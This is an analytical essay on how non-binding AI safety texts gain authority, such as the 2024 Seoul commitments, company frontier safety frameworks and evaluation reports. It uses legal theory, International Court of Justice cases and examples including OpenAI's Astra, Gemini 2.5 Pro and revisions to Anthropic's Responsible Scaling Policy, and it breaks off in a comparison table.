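# When Non-Binding AI Safety Frameworks and Evaluation Reports Gain Authority

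## Soft law, authority and how to tell whether a document has it

Much of the governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rests on documents that bind nobody by their own terms. Companies publish policies on what they will do if a model proves dangerous, governments and companies agree joint pledges, officials oversee codes of practice, and testing organisations report their findings about a model. The commitments in these documents are often loose. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, leading developers promised, in effect, to keep severe risks within acceptable levels.

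Nobody can comply with such a promise until someone decides which harms are severe, how to estimate their likelihood, what level of risk is acceptable and who judges whether a model has exceeded it. For example, one developer may decide that the risk of biological weapons is unacceptable once a model gives a novice measurable help with any single step of making a known pathogen. Another may draw the line only where a novice could carry out the whole process with the model's help. With the same model and test results, the first developer may hold the model back while the second releases it, and both can claim to have kept their word. The wording of the promise doesn't settle which interpretation is right. Whoever interprets it, whether the company's own safety staff, an outside tester, a regulator or a judge, makes that choice and so largely determines what the developer must do to keep the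 promise.

### The documents and their names

Lawyers call such documents soft law, meaning written norms that are meant to guide conduct but are not legally binding in themselves. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, defines the term similarly. His examples include the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, use a broader definition that covers any mechanism that helps steer AI towards ethically desirable goals, such as insurers' requirements for cover. But an insurer's condition is usually a term of a contract, and a policyholder who ignores it can lose money in court. The narrower definition is therefore more useful for asking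 how a text without legal force gains authority.

In AI, the central document of this kind is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.) Its key part is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The two developers in the biology example disagree about where to set such a threshold.

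An evaluation report is a published account of tests on a model or of a review of a developer's safety claims. Its author may be the developer or a third-party evaluator, which is an outside organisation that carries out such tests or reviews. Developers commonly present their test results in a system card, the safety document they publish with a model.

Testers still have to interpret a framework's threshold after it is set. If the threshold is "meaningful help to a novice", they must decide who counts as a novice, what the novice would have managed with a search engine alone, and how large a difference is meaningful. Whoever designs the test therefore decides part of what the original promise means, even though they may not have signed any commitment themselves.

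### Influence, practical authority and legal effect

People may quote a document widely because they find it persuasive, but it has influence rather than authority if nobody treats departing from it as a fault. The ethics guidelines drawn up by a European Union (EU) expert group in 2019 had influence. Pasqua traces the requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights in the EU's AI Act of 2024 back to them, but legislators were free to drop any part they disliked. He also notes that an OECD database lists more than 900 national policies and initiatives, across more than 80 countries, as aligned with the OECD's principles. This count measures influence at most, because a government that already wanted transparency rules would have produced an aligned policy without the OECD.

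Practical authority is stronger. A document has it when the people it addresses treat an instruction as a reason to comply because it is in the document, even where they would have chosen otherwise. Britain's Takeover Code worked like this from 1968 until 2006. The panel that wrote and applied the code had no statutory backing, but companies bidding for one another generally followed its rulings, including ones they disliked. Their motives were surely mixed, since a bidder who defied the panel risked losing the cooperation of other City institutions.

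A document has legal effect when a law, a regulator or a court attaches consequences to following it or departing from it. EU product law commonly does this through harmonised standards, which are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request and that the EU cites in its Official Journal. Using them is voluntary in principle, but a manufacturer that meets one gets a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities assume it complies with the law the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The EU's courts have also told national judges to take non-binding recommendations into account.

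A binding law incorporates a non-binding document, such as a harmonised standard, when it requires, rewards or penalises conduct measured against that document. The document stays in use as the measure, so whoever can amend it may be able to change what the law requires. Copying a document's content into binding law is different. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began without binding force, as Wallach and colleagues note, and treaty drafters later wrote much of its content into binding agreements. States are bound by what those treaties contain, whatever happens to the Declaration.

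A document has normative force when it gives people a reason to act as it directs. The term covers practical authority and legal effect, but not mere influence. In primary standard-setting, a legislature, regulator or recognised standards body sets the requirement itself instead of interpreting someone else's commitment.

### Why authority needs precision

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz explained authority with the example of an arbitrator. Two people who cannot settle a dispute ask a third to decide it, and the arbitrator does so by weighing the considerations that already applied to them. Raz argued that the decision then gives each of them a reason to act that does not depend on its content, since they would have had the same kind of reason if the arbitrator had decided the other way. The decision also replaces some of their own reasons, so a party who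 reconsiders the merits and obeys only if they conclude the arbitrator was right is treating the ruling as advice.

Raz also argued that authority is justified, roughly, when people will act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trusting their own judgement. A skilled outside tester might meet this condition for a company that cannot judge its own product impartially. Evidence about a company's conduct can settle whether it defers to the tester, but not whether it ought to.

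It follows from Raz's account that a directive can replace a person's own reasoning only if they can find out what it requires without repeating that reasoning. If the arbitrator tells the two parties to do whatever is fair, they are no better off, because they were asking what is fair. A loose commitment, such as a promise to keep severe risks within acceptable levels, has the same defect. To find out what it requires, a developer has to decide what is acceptable, and so acts on its own judgement. A capability threshold with a named test attached largely avoids this problem.

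In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal use three dimensions of what they call legalisation to describe how law-like a norm is. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how far the rule specifies what they must do. Delegation is how far the parties have given someone else the power to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Hard law is high on all three, and law becomes softer as any of them weakens.

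The opening promise about severe risks is low on all of these dimensions, but a document can be high on one and low on another. A company's safety framework may be quite precise while creating little or no legal obligation and delegating no authority to anyone outside the company. A treaty may fully bind its parties and name a court to hear disputes, yet leave its central term undefined.

AI rules outside the United States and China are uneven in this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined individual provisions in places that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one of the twenty. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, the broad class of models at issue. Definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy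 documents, so the precise texts are mostly not the binding ones. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on what it finds. These figures come from a working paper and don't cover the countries where the companies that build the largest models are based.

Schwab and colleagues remark that the language is most precise where precision has the least consequence. That seems right for legal penalties today, but it would stop being right if a judge or regulator used the guidance to settle the meaning of a main term that a statute leaves open. The guidance would then determine nearly everything a company had to do to meet its duty under the statute.

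For the same reason, a precise interpretation can matter more than the vague text it interprets. A vague text rules out very little, so almost anyone accused of breaking it can offer a reading under which they complied. When someone first publishes a number or a test, it is only one more opinion about what the text means. Once others begin to use it, engineers can plan around it, outsiders can check whether a company meets it, and a company that departs from it is expected to explain why.

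### Two UN committees and one court

International human rights law has used this arrangement for decades. States sign a broadly worded treaty and set up a committee of independent experts to supervise it. The committee publishes non-binding interpretations of the treaty. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, decides disputes between states and has had to consider how much weight to give those interpretations.

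It did so in the case of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman living in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The authorities arrested him in November 1995, held him for 66 days and expelled him in January 1996. Guinea took up his case. Article 13 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to expel a lawfully resident foreigner only through a decision "in accordance with law". That phrase leaves open whether a state complies merely by following its own statutes, whatever they contain. The International Court of Justice held in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010) that the domestic law must itself be compatible with the Covenant and that the expulsion must not be arbitrary.

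The judges then found that the case law of the Human Rights Committee "fully corroborated" their reading of the Covenant. They wrote that they were "in no way obliged" to follow the Committee, but that they should "ascribe great weight" to the interpretation of an independent body established specifically to supervise the treaty. They wanted international law to be clear and consistent, and individuals and states to be able to rely on it.

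Great weight is less than authority in Raz's sense. A court that gives an opinion great weight considers it alongside other reasons and may still decide against it, whereas an arbitrator's ruling excludes some of those other reasons. In this case the judges had already reached the same view, so deferring did not require them to change it. Much of the breach they went on to find was a failure to follow Congolese law, since the government had not consulted its National Immigration Board or given any real reasons for the expulsion.

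A harder case arose from the United Arab Emirates' decision in June 2017 to bar Qatari nationals from entering and give Qatari residents fourteen days to leave. Qatar sued under the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (CERD), which covers distinctions based on "national or ethnic origin". The outcome depended on whether national origin includes a person's present nationality. The committee that supervises CERD had said in 2004 that treating people differently because of their citizenship is discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. The committee relied on this view in August 2019 when it agreed to examine Qatar's complaint about the same measures.

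The International Court of Justice, in *Application of the CERD* (2021), reached the opposite conclusion by eleven votes to six. The judges began with the Convention's wording, reasoning that origin denotes a bond at birth while nationality is a legal status that can change during a lifetime. They pointed to another paragraph of the same article, under which the Convention does not apply to distinctions between citizens and non-citizens. They then considered the Convention's purpose, which they linked to decolonisation, and its drafting history. They turned to the CERD Committee's position only after these steps. They recalled the *Diallo* formula, under which the Court gives a committee's interpretation great weight but has no obligation to follow it, and said that they had "carefully considered" the Committee's position, but they did not change their conclusion.

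The judges described each committee as an independent expert body established specifically to supervise its treaty, so the committees' standing does not explain the different result. This time, however, the Court and the committee disagreed, and the weight given to a committee's view can make a visible difference only when they disagree. Ulfstein (2022), in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*, observes that the judges did not indicate that they had given the CERD Committee's view any weight, and he argues that they should have shown where the Committee went wrong. Two of the dissenting judges, Bhandari and Robinson, also complained that the majority had not explained why it departed from the Committee's view. Ulfstein adds that the Court could not avoid the conflict by treating the questions as different, because it and the Committee were interpreting the same obligation.

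The majority has a reasonable defence. States arguably made the Court the tribunal of last resort under CERD, as Ulfstein accepts. The Emirates had also argued that the Committee relied only on its own "constant practice" and neglected the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation. The judges did not endorse that criticism, but they applied those rules step by step, so anyone can check their reasoning. Even so, the Court had promised more than a careful reading in *Diallo*. In both judgments, the judges reached their own position and no committee's view changed it.

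A dispute at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, went further, because the people affected by an interpretation challenged the interpreter's authority. The ILO's Convention No. 87 of 1948 protects freedom of association but does not mention strikes. Its independent Committee of Experts read a right to strike into the text, and human rights courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa adopted that reading, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*. Employers' representatives challenged it systematically from 1989, as *O direito de greve* recounts. They denied that the Committee could interpret the Convention, a power the ILO's constitution reserves to the International Court of Justice. After they openly broke with the consensus in 2012, they could claim that the ILO itself was divided.

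In May 2026 the International Court of Justice (2026) gave an advisory opinion that the Convention protects the right to strike, by ten votes to four, as Common Dreams' *Labor Unions Celebrate World Court Ruling Enshrining Right to Strike* (2026) reports. The opinion is itself non-binding, and Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026) quotes the Court's president as saying that it does not determine the right's precise content, scope or conditions. Commentators differ on what the Committee of Experts gained. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice* says the opinion supports the weight of the ILO committees' pronouncements. Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World Unite and Strike* is more doubtful, and heads its discussion of the same point "An Answer in a Non-Answer?" The Court agreed with the Committee's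 reading of the Convention, but the Committee's claim to be its interpreter remains less secure.

### Four questions to put to any document

A document's formal status is thus a poor guide to its authority. Conduct is a better guide, and four questions identify the conduct that matters.

1. Whose reading prevails in a dispute? A loose text gives power to whoever has the last word on it. In the case about Qatari nationals that was the Court, and the CERD Committee's reading gave way. Where nobody has named an interpreter, the last word tends to stay with the party that made the promise.

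2. Do people comply because the instruction is in the document, or would they have acted that way anyway? The judges in *Diallo* agreed with the Human Rights Committee, but they set out their own reading first, so their agreement is weak evidence of its authority. A company that publishes a description of its existing habits and then keeps to them raises the same doubt. Better evidence would be a practice that changed after the document appeared, or a decision that managers had opposed until someone pointed to the text.

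3. What happened when compliance was costly? Pasqua observes that soft law relies on reputation, public scrutiny and internal company governance, and that firms or states may ignore it under strong commercial or political pressure. A developer that runs the tests it promised in a quiet month has given up little. Delaying a profitable release while a competitor goes ahead is another matter. A breach can be informative too, depending on whether anyone treated it as a fault and made the developer answer for it.

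4. Can the party bound by the document rewrite it or choose its interpreter? The employers at the ILO could not rewrite Convention No. 87 on their own, so they went after the Committee of Experts. A company with its own safety framework usually has an easier time, since it can publish a new version and hire the evaluator. The power to amend does not make a rule empty, and legislatures amend statutes all the time. Much depends on whether the company must give notice and reasons, whether anyone outside it can object, and whether the new wording arrives before or after the decision that the old wording would have blocked.

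## The Seoul commitments and the company frameworks written to meet them

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later. Each company committed to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

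AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds. They also promise to continue with a model only if they assess that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If mitigations cannot keep it there, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

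The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" does not specify who makes that judgment. The law firm Freshfields took it to be the company itself, which is the natural reading. The UK government said that companies would take input on their thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but this does not give those actors a veto. The commitments define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "severe".

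The Seoul commitments give each company wide freedom over where to set its thresholds, but they are firmer about procedure. Each signatory promises to set thresholds, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that it would find intolerable. It also promises to publish its reasons if it changes its approach. The text states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to do so.

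Critics objected from the start that no international agreement existed on the "red lines" for dangerous development, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reported. Four developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release, but the article cited a Politico report that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI institute that access by late April 2024. The British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

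The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps an index of the documents called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. When METR compiled it, four of the original sixteen signatories had published no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Of the remaining ten, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), so the Seoul promise can explain at most seven frameworks. Seven new frameworks is still a real change in practice, though a company gives up far less by writing a document than by holding back a model, and the commitments set no penalty for missing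 the deadline.

### One risk, three thresholds

Biological weapons are the best risk to compare because most of the frameworks cover them. The table shows how three companies define the level of help with such weapons at which a model calls for stronger safeguards. Google's definition comes from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The definitions from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All three also cover chemical weapons, and Google's and Microsoft's extend to radiological and nuclear ones.

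| | OpenAI, "High" | Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Microsoft, "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | An actor with low to medium resources | A medium-skilled person, such as a science graduate, or an expert with a PhD |
| What the help must achieve | Creating a known threat | Additional expected harm at "severe scale" in Google's reference scenarios | Developing and delivering a known threat (medium-skilled person) or a novel one (expert) |
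| Compared with what | Tools available in 2021 | A baseline without generative AI | The definition names no baseline |

Suppose tests show a model can guide a biology graduate through growing a known pathogen but cannot help spread it. The model has probably reached OpenAI's threshold, because creating the threat is enough, but probably not Microsoft's, because the person must also be able to deliver the weapon. Nobody outside Google could say what Google's definition requires, because that depends on its reference scenarios and on how much harm counts as severe. Google's framework has a lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe", but it does not define the boundary between the two.

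The labels add to the confusion, since OpenAI's "novice" and Microsoft's "medium-skilled" actor could easily be the same person. Microsoft argues that its qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while risk assessment methods are still immature. That is a fair point about the science, but the flexibility also makes it harder for anyone outside the company to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

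The baselines matter because each new model adds only a little to the one before. A company that compared its model with those already on the market might never find a meaningful increase, even as the total help available to a would-be attacker kept growing. OpenAI and Google avoid this by measuring against a world without today's chatbots.

However, rivals' products affect the decision at a later stage. When a Google model has reached a misuse threshold, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable partly by looking at other publicly available models. If they are similarly capable and poorly protected, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

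One argument for this practice is that withholding a model may prevent very little harm if an equally dangerous one is already on the market. The Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by deployment context and other risk factors, so the practice is arguably consistent with the commitments. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google nearly concedes this problem when it writes that some mitigations protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest changes, including stronger security levels, but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

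Companies also decide which risks count as severe, and OpenAI and Google, which signed the same promise about severe risks, have made different choices. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. On that basis it removed persuasion, which the first version of its framework had covered. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that the need for a wider response from society does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, which it calls exploratory.

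The thresholds can still affect what a company does. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI had paused many Astra-related research workloads until they met a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By pausing work on a flagship model because of a threshold, managers treated it as more than a description of their habits. But OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed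 the thresholds in it.

### From separate policies to a common format

By its own account, METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. In August 2024, METR published a survey of what the three existing frameworks had in common. By the December 2025 edition there were twelve, and METR checked each for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Only seven commit the company to tests that try to draw out a model's full capabilities.

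METR's counts can also be used to check compliance with the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised to set thresholds, but METR finds no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain, but three of the twelve frameworks have no conditions for halting deployment, and four (Amazon's, Cohere's, Naver's and xAI's) have none for halting development.

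A company drafting its first framework in early 2025 could use a list of common elements as a template, looking up which sections its competitors had included and copying the structure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, also helped by publishing a brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024, followed by technical reports on matters such as thresholds and capability assessments. Google's current framework cites both METR's index of frameworks and the Forum's reports as part of the discussion that informed it. The core components of Google's framework are now standard: identify dangerous capability levels, test for them, prepare mitigations, and involve outsiders where appropriate.

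METR claims no authority for this work. It states that indexing a document is not an endorsement, and *Published company policies* describes METR's own draft frameworks as illustrations rather than recommendations. The Forum's members were largely writing guidance for themselves. Even so, a company without a threshold now has a visible gap in a table, which it would not have had in 2023. METR and the Forum standardised the headings, but each company still chose what to write under them.

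The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. It says that most risk management is still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of the practices legal requirements.

### What the scores measure

The most detailed study of whether companies keep such promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored sixteen companies on an earlier set. Seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

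The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping each promise, so the researchers first had to decide. They broke the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no indicators, each worded as an excerpt from the original. The commitment to research on societal risks, for example, became four questions, one of which was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. The researchers then looked for evidence on each indicator in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. A company scored one on an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence and zero if they did not.

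The sixteen companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven scoring zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and that a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. Some signatories barely develop models and so have few weights to protect. Apple had been a signatory for only five months when the researchers stopped collecting evidence. A high score doesn't show that the commitments had an effect, since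 a company might have run the same tests without any promise to the White House. The firmest finding is that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so more than a year later outsiders still could not tell whether companies had kept many of them.

Two other organisations grade companies more broadly. SaferAI, a French non-profit, assesses the frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In a study from late 2025, its researchers scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, with results from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practices would still have scored only 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was the lack of any quantitative limit on acceptable risk. Most of the companies had not set one, although they had promised to identify intolerable risks.

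The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gives AI companies letter grades for their safety practices as a whole. In the December 2025 edition of its index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five companies received a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control.

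In both sets of grades, Anthropic and OpenAI lead and no company does well, but the middle rankings differ. SaferAI's July 2025 ratings put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the Future of Life Institute ranks Google well above Meta. This difference is unsurprising, since SaferAI graded the text of each company's policy and the Future of Life Institute graded a wider range of conduct. SaferAI's method would not detect a company that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it.

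### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to an accusation that the company had broken a specific promise. Google had committed, at the White House and again at Seoul, to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. Developers usually do this in a system card, which Google calls a model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without one. A Google product manager told reporters that the company had tested the model for safety but considered the release experimental, and would publish the documentation once the model became generally available.

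Google published a six-page card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Policy researchers objected that it was late and lacked detail. The card also did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework, so readers could not tell whether the company had run the tests that its own policy called for. Google published a longer version in late April.

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute.

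Google had a defence in the wording of the Seoul text, which requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google maintained that it had done so. The text also requires public transparency but sets no deadline for publishing a report. The critics replied that a safety report is much less useful once the public has been using the model for weeks, and that a company cannot postpone its duties by calling a public release experimental. The dispute depended on what "deploying" meant, and the signatories had given nobody the power to decide that.

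Google claimed to have complied, although it could have said that the commitments were voluntary and that it owed nobody an explanation. This suggests that it wanted to avoid an open breach. The reply is weak evidence that the commitments had practical authority, since Google relied on its own interpretation of them to claim compliance.

Google faced no penalty. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on its framework tests around the same time. The parliamentarians' letter may have contributed to this, but so may the EU's legal duties for general-purpose models, which had begun to apply that August, and the accompanying code of practice, which Google had signed. Google's current framework treats any release of a model outside the company as an external deployment and generally requires assessment before the first one, so an "experimental"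 label would no longer postpone the tests. The framework still sets no deadline for publishing the results.

### Whether more promises make each one weaker

Some lawyers distrust soft law because it is easy to produce. The French jurist Prosper Weil warned in 1983 that blurring the line between binding and non-binding norms would weaken international law as a whole. Applied to AI, the argument is that each new pledge requires little of its signatories and earns them some good publicity. As pledges accumulate, journalists and officials have less attention to give each one, and a company that falls short on one can point to its signature on the next.

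Besides the promises on frameworks and thresholds, the Seoul text lists eight "best practices", including outside testing, protection of model weights and public reporting. These match the eight White House commitments almost item for item. Companies that had signed in 2023 were promising the same things again ten months later, before anyone had checked whether they had kept their first promises. Of the eleven companies that scored zero on weight security in Wang and colleagues' study, four (Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Meta) had signed both texts by the study's evidence cutoff. All four had promised twice to protect model weights but had published no evidence that they were doing so.

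At the end of November 2026, OpenAI urged leading developers to agree that each must demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing the next capability threshold, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). OpenAI and its main rivals had already promised something close to this at Seoul. The new proposal adds shared standards, so that a cautious company would not lose business to a careless one. This addition is sensible, but it is also an admission that thresholds each company sets for itself do not solve the problem.

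Defenders of soft law reply that early texts give later legislators a vocabulary, and there is good evidence for this too. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Legislators in 2025 could take the concepts of a safety framework and a capability threshold from documents that a dozen companies already had.

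The two arguments fit different kinds of text. The inflation argument is convincing for general promises that companies repeat in nearly the same words, but much weaker for documents that make an earlier promise more specific, as the Seoul thresholds did for the White House's broad language on safety. Legislators could use the threshold because they could write it into a rule, and one voluntary text introducing it would probably have served them as well as five.

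*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable systems, but rates them the weakest in design of the six arrangements it compares. A law that borrows the vocabulary of these commitments does not automatically fix their design. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, but lets the developer choose the thresholds in it. A company that promised at Seoul to decide which risks it would find intolerable now has a legal duty in California to abide by that decision, though it can change the decision by revising its framework.

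## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the power to rewrite one's own rule

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. No other framework has a longer record of how a company behaves under a rule that it wrote, interprets and can change. Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. In the February 2026 revision, it withdrew its best-known promise, to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards were not ready.

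### How the original policy worked

In its post announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the original design as a set of "if-then" commitments. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous capabilities, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. If a model's capabilities exceeded a certain level, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could not go on to train or deploy the model.

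Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 was stricter and applied to more capable ones. Anthropic defined both in detail but left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined, because it did not yet know what those models would need. The promise to pause was therefore least precise for the most dangerous models, where Anthropic would probably give up the most by pausing.

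The first version also set rules for testing. Anthropic had to repeat its tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or after three months of further refinement. The tests had to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of the threshold.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and found that it had not fully kept these rules. In its public change log, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one domain were not designed around the sixfold margin. By publishing these lapses, Anthropic treated departures from the policy as faults it had to answer for, which is a sign of practical authority. It then changed the rules it had missed, extending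 the interval to six months and dropping the fixed margin in the second version of the policy. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its own compliance.

The same revision made one rule stricter. Anthropic replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If the results were inconclusive, the company could no longer treat the model as safe merely because no test had shown it to be dangerous.

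Other developers soon copied the form. OpenAI published a framework with thresholds, tests and matching safeguards in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way such practices spread. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This was influence rather than authority, because nobody at the time would have considered a rival at fault for having no framework.

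### The activation of ASL-3 in May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, that uncertainty was enough to require the stricter safeguards.

The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says that it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, and that it put the standard into practice "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", though it gives no figure. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from scientists, but Anthropic did not have to give up the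 release.

Anthropic might well have built classifiers without the policy. Many of its staff joined because they worried about such risks, and some other companies have since introduced similar filters for biological weapons. The policy more plausibly changed the timing. The evidence about Opus 4 was ambiguous, and a company with no rule for such cases could have released the model first and continued studying it. Anthropic says the policy worked as a "forcing function" that made safeguards a requirement for launch across a large and growing organisation. This is the company's own account, but it fits the order of events.

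Another event that month counts against the policy. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it had to stop. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the biological danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that defeated the classifiers than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights.

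That argument may be right. But Anthropic revised the standard just as it was about to apply for the first time, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company could have met the earlier version. If it could not, that version would have required it to delay a flagship model. The activation is therefore moderate evidence that the policy had practical authority over safeguards against misuse, and much weaker evidence that it had such authority over security.

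### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025, opened by describing itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this general promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do. The table compares the two versions for a model that Anthropic considers "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

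| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
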